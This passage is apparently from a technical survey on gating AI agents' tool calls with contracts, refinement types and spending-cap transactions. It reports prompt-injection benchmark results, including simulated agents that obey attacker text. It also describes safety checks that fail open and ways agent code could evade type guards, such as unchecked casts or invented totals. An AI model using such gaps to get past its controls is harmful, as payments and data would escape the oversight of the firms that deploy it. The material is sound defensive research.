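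Meijer connects this to the *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. To reason about an action, one needs to know what it leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. A *frame condition* is the part of a postcondition that states what must stay the same. Meijer adds one to the tool. With a slip in the printed formula corrected, it reads:

```
delete_file(pattern)
  ensures: ∀ file: file ∈ glob(pattern) ⇒ file ∉ fileSystem
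  ensures: ∀ file: file ∉ glob(pattern) ⇒
             (file ∈ fileSystem ⇔ file ∈ old(fileSystem))
```

Files that don't match the pattern now stay as they were. Meijer writes that the *.txt plan then fails verification, but with these formulas it still passes. Suppose the folder also contains notes.txt. That file matches *.txt, so the tool's frame condition doesn't protect it, and the task's postcondition still mentions only foo.txt and bar.txt. To reject the plan, the task needs a frame condition of its own:

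```
delete_files()
  ensures: foo.txt ∉ fileSystem ∧ bar.txt ∉ fileSystem
  ensures: ∀ file: file ∉ {foo.txt, bar.txt} ⇒
             (file ∈ fileSystem ⇔ file ∈ old(fileSystem))
```

The table shows whether a verifier, using only the contracts, can prove that a plan works whatever files the folder contains.

| Frame condition | Delete *.txt in one call | Delete foo.txt, then bar.txt |
|---|---|---|
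| None | Accepted | Rejected |
| On the tool only | Accepted | Accepted |
| On the task only | Rejected | Rejected |
| On both | Rejected | Accepted |

Without any frame conditions, the verifier accepts the destructive plan and rejects the careful one, because the tool's contract allows a call to change any file outside its pattern. For example, the contract allows the call that deletes bar.txt to also restore foo.txt. Meijer's addition to the tool is necessary because it fixes this and makes the careful plan provable, but it is not sufficient.

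The tool's developer can write the tool's frame condition once, but the task's frame condition depends on what the user asked for. A sensible default for the task is to allow changes only to the items the user named. The firm needs this default for payments too. If a user asks the agent to pay two invoices and it calls a tool that pays all open invoices, the tool pays those two but also a third that the firm was disputing.

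### Why a postcondition can come too late

In a database, a postcondition can prevent harm because the database can undo a transaction that fails the check at commit. A bank transfer cannot be undone this way, so if the gate detects after step 3 that 12,000 has gone to the wrong account, the firm can only ask for the money back. Meijer objects to monitoring in general on these grounds, since part of the damage may already have happened by the time a monitor detects a violation. He proposes to verify the agent's whole plan before any of it runs, which is also the aim of refinement types.

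The firm therefore has to take each result it cares about and find a condition that it can test before it sends the money.

| Wanted afterwards | Test before sending |
|---|---|
| The balance is not negative | x + 20 ≤ available |
| The supplier has received at most 5,000 today | paid_today(r) + x ≤ 5,000 |
| The money is in the supplier's account | The account number equals the one on the approved list |
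| The agent has settled only the invoice it was asked to pay | The call names that invoice, and x equals its amount |
| The bank has charged at most 20 | None, unless the bank quotes the fee first |

The same method works for the text files. The tool removes exactly the files that match the pattern, so the task's frame condition holds afterwards if and only if the pattern matches no existing files other than foo.txt and bar.txt. Before the tool runs, the gate can expand the pattern and refuse the call if any other file matches.

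Some results, such as the fee on a transfer, depend on the outside world, so no test on the firm's own state can determine them in advance. Where the service allows it, a tool can first create a draft transfer, then read back the recipient, amount and fee that the bank has recorded, and confirm the transfer only if they are correct.

Postconditions can still protect later payments, though not the one already sent. If the bank charges 35, the assumption behind the precondition was wrong, and the gate can stop all further payments until somebody corrects it.

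### Gains in task success

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives every tool a Hoare-style contract and keeps a trusted state of verified facts, each with a name, a value and a type. When the model requests a tool, ToolGate retrieves up to ten candidates, ranks them and removes those whose preconditions are false. It then runs one of the remaining tools and adds the result to the trusted state if it satisfies the postcondition. Otherwise, ToolGate discards the result and tries another tool. In one example, a weather service returns a temperature but omits the humidity that the contract requires, so ToolGate calls a different one.

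With GPT-5.2, ToolGate completed on average 57.0% of tasks in three areas of MCP-Universe, a benchmark that connects agents to running services such as maps and code repositories. The best of the other methods completed 51.5%. Liu and colleagues then removed parts of the contracts to see which mattered:

| Version of ToolGate | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full contracts | 57.0% |
| No preconditions | 52.5% |
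| No postconditions | 46.2% |
| Neither | 37.6% |

The contracts clearly helped, although the lead over other methods was only two tasks in both repository management (15 solved against 13, out of 33) and financial analysis (36 against 34, out of 40).

Both benchmarks score whether the agent finished its task, not whether it did harm, and ToolGate guarantees only that the results entering its records have been verified. Postconditions contributed more to success than preconditions did, probably because many failures show up only in the result. On MCP-Universe, ToolGate rejected 17.6% of all calls before they ran and 11.8% afterwards. Empty results were the largest group among those rejected afterwards. Repeating a search that returned nothing does little harm, but if the calls had been payments, that 11.8% would already have gone out before ToolGate rejected them.

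Three features of the design would be dangerous in a payment gate. First, when a postcondition fails, ToolGate keeps the old state and tries another tool, so it could pay the same invoice twice. Second, the published algorithm tests the precondition before the model has chosen the arguments, so the test couldn't compare an amount with a cap. (The reported rejections include invented identifiers, however, so the software that Liu and colleagues tested may check arguments as well.) Third, the formal definition of the weakest precondition requires only that *some* acceptable result exists. This is harmless if a tool gives one definite result in each state, as Liu and colleagues assume. But if the fee could be anything from 0 to 20, the condition would become b ≥ x, because the fee might be zero, and a larger fee could then overdraw the account.

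Shan and colleagues also measured savings rather than harm. Their detector identifies what a coding agent's proposed action presupposes, such as that a file exists or a module is installed, and tests this in about 1.5 milliseconds. On 2,508 actions labelled by experts, 94% of its warnings were correct, and it caught about 72% of the invalid calls, judging from its reported scores. In a live test on 79 tasks, it cut running time by 15.8% and the amount of text the model processed by 11.8%, while the agent solved about as many tasks as before.

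### Forbidden actions that contracts blocked

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) comes closer to measuring harm. Its system, ContrAgent, puts the contract on the agent instead of the tool. An *assume-guarantee contract* pairs an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee that the agent must meet as long as the assumption holds. For refunds, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee might be that the agent refunds only what they allow. A report can then show whether the agent or its surroundings broke the contract, so Meyer's question of fault applies again.

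In one example, the agent must obtain approval before a refund and may refund at most 42 dollars. It obtains approval and then proposes a refund of 50 dollars. The gate checks the proposed call against the guarantee and blocks it before the refund runs. It also returns an explanation so that the agent can try something else. A contract can cover the order of calls and running counts as well as single calls.

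Xiao and colleagues tested this on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven domains, including banking and healthcare. Some tasks involve requests that the domain's written procedure permits, and others involve requests that it forbids. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and ran 40 tasks in each domain.

| Control | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
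| None, and the agent doesn't know the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judges every call | 24% | 98% |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% |

The prompt and the second model also blocked most forbidden tasks, but they stopped much legitimate work too. The difference grew with the length of the procedure. On tasks with ten or more rules, the agent with the procedure in its prompt completed only 18% of permitted tasks, while the agent under contracts completed all of them. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share of forbidden tasks blocked by the prompt fell from 94% to 45%, while the share blocked by contracts stayed at 98%. The weaker model completed fewer permitted tasks under contracts, 68% instead of 90%, because contracts can't make an agent more competent.

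The 98% measures obedience to the benchmark's rules, because Xiao and colleagues derived the contracts from the same procedures that define which tasks are forbidden. It also doesn't apply to all unsafe behaviour in the benchmark. When they replayed 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had broken a procedure, the contracts caught 75.1% of them, and only 54.7% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers attribute the misses to rules the contracts didn't cover, not to errors in evaluating the contracts. For 19 of 23 models, the contracts wrongly blocked under 1% of recorded safe runs.

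They also used AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. The contracts blocked consequential calls whose target, such as a recipient, came from a tool's output and was not among the task's legitimate targets. Across 22 models, this reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. (A version that learned from the recorded attacks reached 1.7%, but it was tested on those same attacks.) The legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, whereas a firm would have to maintain its own list. Because these were replays, they can't show whether an agent would have found another way to carry out the attack after a call was blocked.

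In 82% of the attacks that got through, the agent made no malicious tool call. It gave the attacker's answer in its reply, for instance, or abandoned the user's task. In the other 18%, it made a harmful call in which every argument was a legitimate value, like the firm's agent paying 1,200 to the wrong approved supplier.

The benchmark τ²-bench scores customer-service agents by the final state of a database, which amounts to a postcondition on the task. Claude 3.7, an older model, passed between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain. When Xiao and colleagues also required that no attempt break any of 37 policy rules, the figure fell to 0% in every domain. Most of this drop came from a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn, which is not a serious harm. But they also found that other models broke rules in runs that ended in the right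 state, and a test of the final state alone would have missed these violations.

Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent derives from, and independent results would be valuable.

### Contracts on the model's own replies

A language model is also a supplier. The program around it sends a request and acts on the reply, for example by running the tool the model chose. Weng and colleagues studied 496 places where this happens in 40 open-source agent systems. For each place, one AI agent wrote the conditions the program needed from a description of the task, without access to the code. Another agent extracted the conditions the code enforced. Human reviewers checked the work at every stage.

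At 82% of the places where the programs called the model, the code checked something both before and after the call. But the programs fully enforced only 37% of the 2,699 conditions they needed, and only 5.3% of the places met their whole contract. Conditions on the reply had the most gaps, at 72%. The programs tended to check a reply's format but not whether the action it proposed was acceptable.

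Several of the failures were in the safety checks themselves. Gemini CLI, a coding agent, has an optional feature that uses a model to check whether a tool call complies with a security policy. If the request to the model fails, or the model's answer is empty or unreadable, the code allows the call. In the web agent Skyvern, a policy component rejected a forbidden click in every test run, but the code that performs clicks never read the decision.

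Most missing conditions would not have led to harm. Weng and colleagues traced where each bad reply could go and judged 17% of the missing conditions exploitable, but the condition itself would have stopped or narrowed the attack in only 7%. That 7% came from 60 distinct flaws. In tests, 38 of the 60 led to the bad outcome, nearly all with a real model in the loop. Some did so without an attacker. For example, the agent JARVIS is supposed to choose from a short list of tools, but in all five runs the model named a tool outside the list and the program accepted it.

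Weng and colleagues then wrote a code fix for each of the 38 flaws, ranging from 1 to 366 lines. The original exploit failed in all 38 cases, and a variation of it failed in 35. This is direct evidence that enforcing a missing condition prevents a known harm, though they already knew the exploit when they wrote each fix. They considered 23 flaws completely closed. Many of the other 15 stayed partly open because the fix would have needed a judgement about meaning or a stronger barrier around the code that the agent runs.

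## Refinement types for agent-written code

Some agents write a short program that makes several tool calls, rather than making them one at a time, and the surrounding software runs it. A gate that tests each call as it arrives may block the third call after the first two have already moved money, so Meijer wants to verify the whole program before any of it runs. Refinement types offer a way to do this with a programming language's type checker, which programmers already use.

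### Types with conditions

A *type* describes which values a variable may hold and which values a function accepts. In many languages a compiler checks the types before the program runs and rejects a program that passes the text "twelve" to a function that needs an integer. But the type Int doesn't catch the extra zero in the firm's payment of 12,000. *Refinement Types* (Jhala and Vazou, 2020) gives the similar example of a date, where an ordinary type can ensure that there is a day, a month and a year, but not that the month has that day.

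A *refinement type* adds a logical condition to an ordinary type. For example, this type contains the integers from 1 to 5,000:

{v : Int | 0 < v ≤ 5000}

The letter v stands for the value itself, and the bar means "such that". The condition can also mention other variables, which the firm needs for its daily cap:

pay(spent : Int, x : {v : Int | 0 < v and spent + v ≤ 5000})

Here *spent* is the amount that the supplier has already received today. If it is 3,000, pay accepts amounts from 1 to 2,000.

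A condition on a function's argument acts as a precondition, and a condition on its result acts as a postcondition. Unlike ordinary preconditions and postconditions, these conditions stay attached to the value as it moves through the program. Bovel, Kunčak and Odersky (2026) note in *First-Class Refinement Types for Scala* that if a program takes an item from a list of non-empty strings, the compiler already treats the item as non-empty. Similarly, an amount from a list of amounts below 2,000 needs no new proof that it is below 2,000.

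Jhala and Vazou trace refinement types to 1976. Programmers have since used F*, a language that supports them, to verify cryptographic code that runs in widely used web browsers.

### How the checker decides

A type is a *subtype* of another if a program can use its values wherever the other type is required. For refinement types, this comes down to a logical implication:

{v : Int | p} is a subtype of {v : Int | q} if p implies q for every v

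Suppose the program sets spent to 3,000 and then calls pay(spent, 1800). The checker puts what it can establish about the values on the left and what pay requires on the right:

spent = 3000 and v = 1800 ⇒ 0 < v and spent + v ≤ 5000

It passes this formula to an *SMT solver*, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. (The letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories".) The solver looks for a counterexample, meaning values that satisfy the left side but not the right:

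spent = 3000 and v = 1800 and (v ≤ 0 or spent + v > 5000)

No such values exist, because 1,800 is positive and the new total would be 4,800. The implication is therefore valid and the compiler accepts the call.

For pay(spent, 2400), the solver searches for values that satisfy

spent = 3000 and v = 2400 and (v ≤ 0 or spent + v > 5000)

This time it finds spent = 3,000 and v = 2,400, which add up to 5,400. The implication is false, so the compiler rejects the program and nothing in it runs, including any correct payments on earlier lines.

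The checker can accept a call without knowing the variable's exact value. If the variable has the type {v : Int | 0 < v ≤ 1500}, every value it could hold is acceptable, and the call compiles. If its type is {v : Int | 0 < v ≤ 5000}, the solver can return 2,001 as a counterexample, and the compiler rejects the call even if the variable would have held 1,200. This false block is easy to fix, because whoever wrote the program can add a test of the variable's value and recompile.

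### Why the logic is limited

Jhala and Vazou restrict conditions to a *decidable* logic, in which an algorithm can always determine whether a formula is valid. The logic allows sums, comparisons and combinations with "and", "or" and "not", but excludes statements such as "for every invoice there is an order". SMT solvers can often handle those too, and F* and the verification language Dafny use them this way. But the solver then relies on heuristics and may fail to prove a true condition. With a decidable logic, programmers whose code doesn't compile can at least rule out this kind of solver failure.

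The firm cannot write a condition that converts a payment at a variable exchange rate, because the condition would have to multiply two unknown numbers, which this logic does not allow. Trusted code would have to do the conversion first and pass on the result. For the list of suppliers, the firm can write approved(r) as a condition on the recipient r, but the solver can use only the fact that the same recipient always gives the same answer. The program therefore has to look up whether supplier 17 is approved, and the solver can then carry that fact from one line to another.

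Writing a condition for every intermediate value would be tedious for a person and error-prone for a model. *Liquid Types* (Rondon, Kawaguchi and Jhala, 2008) showed how software can work out most of them. ("Liquid" is short for "logically qualified".) The programmer supplies a small set of simple conditions, such as "greater than 0" and "at most some other variable". The software then finds which of them hold for each value in the program and joins those with "and". Using only the conditions in the set keeps the search automatic, but the software can't discover a condition that the set doesn't cover. For example, it won't find spent + v ≤ 5000 if nothing in the set mentions a sum.

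### Values that arrive while the program runs

A program that pays invoices usually has to read the amount from a file and the day's total from a database. The compiler has neither number, so the program must test them:

```
spent = paid_today(supplier)
x     = invoice.amount
if 0 < x and spent + x <= 5000:
    pay(spent, x)
else:
    refuse(invoice)
```

Inside the first branch, the checker adds the test to the left side of the implication:

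0 < x and spent + x ≤ 5000 ⇒ 0 < x and spent + x ≤ 5000

This implication holds for all values of the variables. Passing the test shows that `x` has the type that `pay` requires. If someone deletes the `if`, the left side no longer constrains `x`, so the solver finds a counterexample, such as `spent = 3,000` and `x = 2,400`, and the program no longer compiles.

The *static check* therefore establishes, before the program runs, that no route through the code reaches pay without a sufficient test, and the *run-time check* decides whether a particular invoice passes. A compiler can't replace the run-time check, but it can catch the kind of mistake that Weng and colleagues found in the web agent Skyvern, where one component rejected a forbidden click but the code that performed the clicks never read the decision. If the clicking function had required evidence of approval in its type, that code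 would not have compiled.

A language can also insert run-time checks itself. Jhala and Vazou describe SAGE, a 2006 system that proved the conditions it could in advance and checked the rest at run time.

An agent writes its program during the task, so the compiler can check some values that an ordinary program would have to check at runtime. A model may read an invoice and then write the number 1800 directly into its code, where the compiler can test it without an "if". The program should still get the day's total from the database, since the model could reproduce it incorrectly.

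*Soteria* (2026) uses both kinds of check on plans that a model writes, but without refinement types. Before any tool runs, it verifies the plan against rules about the order of calls, the relations between values and where data may flow. A monitor then blocks violations during execution. In its evaluation, no run broke the rules, and task success was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points above the best alternative. The proof assumes that each tool behaves as its contract describes, so it can fail in the same way as the travel agent's budget when a hotel charges an unlisted fee.

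### How evidence goes stale

A passed test is evidence about the numbers that the program read, and those numbers are copies. Suppose another agent pays the same supplier between the test and the payment:

| Step | *spent* in the program | Total in the database |
|---|---|---|
| The program reads the total | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| It tests 3,000 + 1,800 ≤ 5,000, which passes | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Another agent pays the supplier 1,500 | 3,000 | 4,500 |
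| The program pays 1,800 | 3,000 | 6,300 |

The program is well typed and the solver made no mistake, but the supplier has received 1,300 more than the cap allows.

A single program can also do this. After the test for 1,800, it might call `pay(spent, 1800)` twice. `spent` still holds 3,000 at the second call, so both calls satisfy the type, and the supplier ends the day with 6,600.

Bovel and colleagues guard against part of the problem by banning variables that can change from conditions. Their compiler rejects this program, in which y must equal x, because a later line could give x a new value:

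```scala
var x = 3
val y: (Int with y == x) = 3
```

The ban doesn't extend to functions that a condition calls. The prototype assumes, without checking, that such a function always returns the same result for the same input. If the firm wrote its condition with paid_today(supplier), which reads a database, the compiler would treat the morning and afternoon results as the same number. Bovel and colleagues call using such a function "a silent logical error".

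They also outline a more flexible method, which they leave to future work. The compiler would record which mutable data each condition reads, and discard the evidence whenever the program writes to that data. This would catch the double payment if `pay` updated the total inside the program, but a compiler can't track what another agent writes to a shared database.

The firm can fix this by having the gate repeat the test at the moment of payment, in the same step that sets the money aside. It could also build this into the types. A function reserve(supplier, x) would test the cap, add x to the day's total and return a reservation, and pay would accept only a reservation. Later payments can't invalidate the reservation, because the total already includes x. The program must still not spend the same reservation twice. *Linear types*, which require a program to use a value exactly once, could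 enforce that. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) names one-time authorisations as a possible extension of its typed agents.

### What a tool schema can state

Most agents already work with a weak form of refinement. The developer of a tool describes its arguments in JSON Schema, a standard format, and software can reject a call that doesn't fit. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, notes that both OpenAI's function calling and the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, check field names, types and lists of permitted values this way. JSON Schema also has ranges and formats. A schema for the firm's payment tool might contain:

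```json
{
  "amount":   { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 5000 },
  "currency": { "enum": ["EUR", "USD"] },
  "pay_on":   { "type": "string", "format": "date" }
}
```

The first line states the same condition as {v : Int | 0 < v ≤ 5000}. The second limits the currency to two values. The third describes a date, but many validators don't enforce formats unless the developer turns on format checking.

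A schema describes only a single call. It can't refer to the database, so it can't state that spent + amount ≤ 5000. It can change the limits on one field when another field has a specific value, such as setting a lower maximum for payments in dollars. But it can't compare two values that both vary, so it can't require that the amount equal the invoice total or that the end date come after the start date.

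The firm could generate a new schema before every call. The schema would list the 40 approved accounts as the permitted recipients and, when the supplier has received 3,000, set a maximum of 2,000. This would copy some of the state into the schema, but the copy can go stale just as the variable did.

### Refinement-typed envelopes for agent skills

Metere applies refinement types to agent *skills*, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Each skill comes with a manifest that lists its capabilities, such as reading files or connecting to the network. When the model requests a tool, its request travels in an "envelope" that names the capability, and one function, dispatch, passes envelopes on to the tools. Its type is:

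dispatch : {e : Envelope | cap(e) ∈ M.caps} → Result

Here cap(e) is the capability that the envelope needs, and M.caps is the list in the manifest. In the terms used for the firm, this refinement type expresses a permission, because its condition concerns neither amounts nor the state.

Metere states a theorem that if dispatch passes the type checker, no envelope outside the manifest can reach a tool, whatever the model does. The proof is a sketch that assumes the developer's chosen type system is sound and that there is no way around dispatch, which has to be established separately.

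The software that Metere released is a set of JavaScript modules with 53 unit tests and no refinement type checker. Its version of dispatch raises an error at run time if the capability is not on the list. A version in F* or Liquid Haskell, which adds refinement types to Haskell, is only an option for developers who want a formal certificate.

The run-time test is probably the more important part. The model produces its envelopes while the system runs, so a compiler cannot inspect them in advance. A type checker could only verify that dispatch tests each one. Metere advises developers to keep either the run-time check or the type, arguing that having both is redundant. This seems wrong for requests from a model, because the run-time test supplies the evidence that the type requires.

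Metere also acknowledges that the world can change between when a call is approved and when it runs, and proposes an audit log as the safeguard. The log shows the discrepancy only after the call has run.

### Language-Based Agent Control

Zhou and colleagues built ELBA, a library in which an agent answers each request with a Haskell program. The surrounding software specifies the type the program must have. If the program doesn't have that type, the compiler's error message goes back to the model, which tries again. Retries were rare in tests, averaging about 0.13 per run.

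Haskell is well suited to limiting agent-written code because its types also record side effects. Suppose the agent behind a public calculator must write an expression of type `Integer`, and a user types "delete all files on the server, then compute the factorial of 5". If the agent writes a program that deletes the files, the compiler rejects it because its type is not `Integer`.

In one case study, an agent compiles bibliographies that may contain only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that writes to the bibliography file accepts only values of the type Trusted, and the agent's code can get such a value only from the function that fetches entries from DBLP. Over 100 tasks, none of the agent's 925 citations were false, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with a web search tool.

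The firm would need the same device to make its refinement type safe. As written above, pay takes the day's total as an argument, so an agent could satisfy the type with an invented total by writing pay(0, 5000). If only a trusted function could produce the total, the agent couldn't invent one.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that if a language's type system guarantees some property for all well-typed programs, the property still holds when those programs call an agent. The proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary function that queries the model, checks the type of the reply and runs it. The resulting program is an ordinary well-typed program, so the language's guarantee covers it, and it makes the same tool calls as the original. The theorem extends existing guarantees to agents but doesn't create new ones, so if the type of `pay` doesn't restrict the amount, the agent can pay any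 amount.

The other two case studies depend partly on run-time checks. The first confines an agent to certain folders, and its code resolves each file path when the program runs. The second tracks where data came from, using an existing Haskell library that raises an error if, for example, an agent that has read an untrusted web page tries to write to the user.

Zhou and colleagues tested this last approach on the Slack tasks in AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark. The four models resisted every standard attack even without any policy. The researchers therefore simulated a worst case, in which any part of the agent that read an attacker's text obeyed it. Between 16% and 42% of attacks then succeeded without the policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. (The benchmark scored 29 runs as successful attacks, but a manual review found no violation in any of them.)

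The policies also blocked a lot of legitimate work. In the simulated attacks, the agents completed 67% to 76% of their tasks without the policies and 40% to 48% with them. Without an attack, they completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks under the policies. CaMeL, an earlier defence that writes its whole plan before it reads any data, completed 4 to 6. Separating the plan from the data, as Meijer also proposes, can therefore reduce task completion even more than checking each new program as the agent writes it.

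None of these case studies puts a condition on a number. Zhou and colleagues mention refinement types only as a possible extension.

### LACUNA

LACUNA follows a similar design in the language Scala. A developer writes agent[T](task), where T is the type of result the program needs, and the model fills the gap with code. Zhao and colleagues checked the implementation with about 400 combinations of host program and generated code, and all gave the expected result. They prove no theorems and rely on the soundness of the Scala compiler.

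The compiler rejected 8.6% of the programs that the models wrote for a set of difficult research questions. In simulated conversations with retail customers, it rejected 22.4% of the programs written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the share ranged from 3.2% on the retail tasks to 89% on telecom support. These rejections kept faulty code from running, but most probably prevented nothing worse than a crash.

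The agent also completed fewer tasks. On τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. A loss of 14 percentage points would matter to most firms, though Zhao and colleagues describe the two approaches as "on par". They suspect that models have seen less Scala than Python in training, in which case better coding models would narrow the gap.

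Zhao and colleagues write that "well-typed is not correct". Code that compiles can still use the wrong algorithm or call the wrong tool. They found some evidence of this on AgentDojo, where 7 of 949 attacks succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 of 949 with o4-mini. An attacker can persuade the model to misuse a tool that it needs for its task without violating the types.

As a next step, they propose letting T carry a refinement, so that a developer could ask for an integer within a bound or a list of a certain length. This would restrict the value that the agent's code returns. To cap payments, the firm would have to refine the argument of pay instead, because the harm comes from a call inside the code, not from the value the code returns.

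### What refinements add to capabilities

LACUNA can also use *capabilities*, values that code must hold to produce a certain effect. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) protect confidential documents using only types that track capabilities. They put the documents in a container whose contents the agent's code can process only with functions that hold no capabilities. Such a function can compare two contracts but can't send them anywhere, because it has no access to files or the network. The compiler verifies this even if the model is working for an attacker.

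Types of this kind determine which effects a program can have and where data can go. They put no limit on size. A program that holds the capability to pay can pay 1 or 12,000, once or fifty times. Refinements add conditions on the values themselves:

| Condition | Tool schema | Capability type | Refinement type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amount is between 1 and 5,000 | Yes | No | Yes |
| The code can pay but can't send email | No | Yes | No |
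| The amount equals the invoice total | No | No | Yes |
| The amount plus the total that the program read is at most 5,000 | No | No | Yes |
| The amount plus the current total in the database is at most 5,000 | No | No | No |

Odersky and colleagues doubt that fully specifying an agent's behaviour is practical, since precise specifications are often unavailable, and they regard types as a lightweight alternative. Their objection to full specification is reasonable, but it is weaker against the cap, which the firm can write in one line and attach to one argument of one function.

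Refinement types are not yet mature in Scala. Bovel and colleagues proved their type system sound for a small core language and checked the proof by computer. Their extension of the Scala compiler is still a prototype, and its solver assumes that the functions in a condition always finish and have no side effects.

Refinements still need capabilities, or something like them, to stop the agent's code from bypassing `pay`. The code could also pass off 2,400 as an amount below 2,000 by using an *unchecked cast*, which makes the compiler treat a value as having a certain type without proof. Odersky and colleagues compile all agent-written code in Scala's safe mode, which forbids these casts.

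## Spending caps and other limits across many actions

Software can check a limit of 5,000 on a single payment from the payment request alone. The firm's cap of 5,000 per supplier per day applies to a sum. To check it, the software needs a record of earlier payments, a time window over which to add them up, and rules about which amounts count. These choices affect how much money can leave the account:

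| Choice | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Window | If the total resets at midnight, a supplier can receive 5,000 at 23:59 and another 5,000 at 00:01. A rolling window of 24 hours prevents this. |
| Fees | Fifty payments of 100 add up to 5,000, but fees of 20 each take another 1,000 out of the account. |
| Refunds | If a promised refund makes room under the cap, the firm can pay another 5,000 before any money comes back. |
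| Pending payments | If only completed payments count, an agent can start ten payments of 5,000 before the first one completes. |
| Currency | A payment in dollars uses up a different share of the cap depending on the day whose exchange rate applies. |

The safer rules are to count a payment from the moment the gate approves it, and a refund only when the money arrives.

### Two agents and one cap

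Suppose supplier 17 has received 3,000 today, and two agents each try to pay it 1,800.

| Agent A | Agent B | Total in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the total | | 3,000 |
| | Reads the total | 3,000 |
| Tests 3,000 + 1,800 ≤ 5,000, which passes | Tests 3,000 + 1,800 ≤ 5,000, which passes | 3,000 |
| Pays 1,800 | | 4,800 |
| | Pays 1,800 | 6,600 |

Either payment alone would have been fine. Programmers call this a *check-then-act race*, and evidence in a typed program goes stale in the same way.

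A lock prevents the race only if the agent holds it from the check until the payment. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) simulated four agents that tried to cancel or change the same retail order. Without any protection, the agents made 4.97 conflicting changes per run. Locking the order during each call, but releasing it between the read and the write, reduced this only to 4.91. Holding the lock for the whole workflow prevented every conflict, but agents then waited 112 milliseconds on average. The wait is longer when a language model has to plan between the read and the write, because a single model call took about 700 milliseconds.

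### Three repairs

If the firm stores a running total for each supplier and day, the database can test the cap and add the payment in one statement:

```sql
UPDATE supplier_day
SET    total = total + 1800
WHERE  supplier = 17 AND day = CURRENT_DATE
  AND  total + 1800 <= 5000;
```

The first agent's update locks the row, so the second agent's update must wait. The database then tests the second update against the new total of 4,800 and changes nothing, because 6,600 is over the cap. As with the silent checks that models wrote in Kalumin and Deshpande's study, the database reports no error. The payment software must therefore treat "no rows changed" as a refusal.

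A firm without a running total has to add up the day's payment rows before inserting a new one. Two agents then read the same rows but insert different ones, so neither has to wait for the other's row lock. This is called *write skew*: two transactions each respect a condition but break it together, because they read the same data and write to different places. *Serialisable* transactions prevent it. The database guarantees that the result is the same as if the transactions had run one after another in some order, and in either order the second payment would fail the test. PostgreSQL does this by cancelling one of the conflicting transactions, which the software must then retry:

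```
repeat:
    begin serialisable transaction
    spent = sum of today's payments to r
    if spent + x > 5000: roll back and refuse
    insert payment of x to r, marked "pending"
    commit
until the commit succeeds
send the money
```

Each retry has to add up the payments again because the old sum is out of date. The instruction to the bank must come after the retry loop, or a retry could pay twice. Retries also waste work. Mohammadi and colleagues used a method that rejects outdated writes in a similar way, and counted three rejections per run with four agents and seven with eight.

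The third repair is to *reserve* the sum before paying, as the gate did in the payment contract. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, give a procedure that checks several limits in one indivisible step. Adapted to the firm, it looks like this:

```
reserve(id, r, x):
    atomically:
        if id already has a reservation: return its status
        for each limit L in (supplier r, this agent, whole firm):
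            if L.paid + L.reserved + x > L.cap: refuse
        for each L: L.reserved += x
        store id, r and x

confirm(id):  atomically, once:  for each L: L.reserved -= x; L.paid += x
cancel(id):   atomically, once:  for each L: L.reserved -= x
```

The first agent reserves 1,800. For the second, the supplier's total would be 3,000 + 1,800 + 1,800 = 6,600, so the gate blocks the reservation. If the bank rejects the first payment, its reservation is cancelled and the second agent can try again. The procedure checks every limit before reserving against any of them, so a refusal never leaves a partial reservation behind. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's test, reserving and confirming took 2.6 millionths of a second on one machine that kept everything in memory. A real payment system would also have to save each reservation to disk.

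### When a payment times out

As in the payment contract, a reservation has to stay in place if the bank doesn't reply. If the gate cancelled it after the money had left, the records would show 3,000 instead of 4,800, and the gate would allow another 1,800.

Many payment services accept an *idempotency key*, which identifies repeated requests as the same payment so that the service doesn't pay twice. This works only if the retry uses the same key. An agent that restarts the task may generate a new one, and the cap won't reliably stop the duplicate payment. It would block a duplicate payment of 1,800 but not one of 900, because two payments of 900 would bring the total to only 4,800. The gate should derive the key from the invoice instead of letting the agent choose it.

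Atomix is a software layer that handles such failures for groups of tool calls. It lets reversible actions run right away and undoes them if the group fails. It holds back irreversible ones, such as emails and transfers, until the whole group is ready and no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. Mohammadi and colleagues tested it with GPT-4.1 on retail customer-service tasks in which each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. In some of these faults, the tool acted but its reply got lost. With Atomix, 17 of 30 tasks finished without leftover or duplicated effects, compared with at most two for most other methods. Restoring a saved checkpoint and replaying from there did about as well, with 16.

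Checkpoints did much worse at preventing irreversible actions. In 500 trials, a workflow failed or lost its justification before it should have sent an email:

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Undoing actions afterwards | 400 |
| Replaying from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool mislabelled | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two others matched Atomix's zero but needed more code for each tool. The last row shows a risk for payments, because Atomix depends on a developer to label each tool correctly. Atomix also has no built-in check for the firm's cap, though developers can add one that runs just before a group commits.

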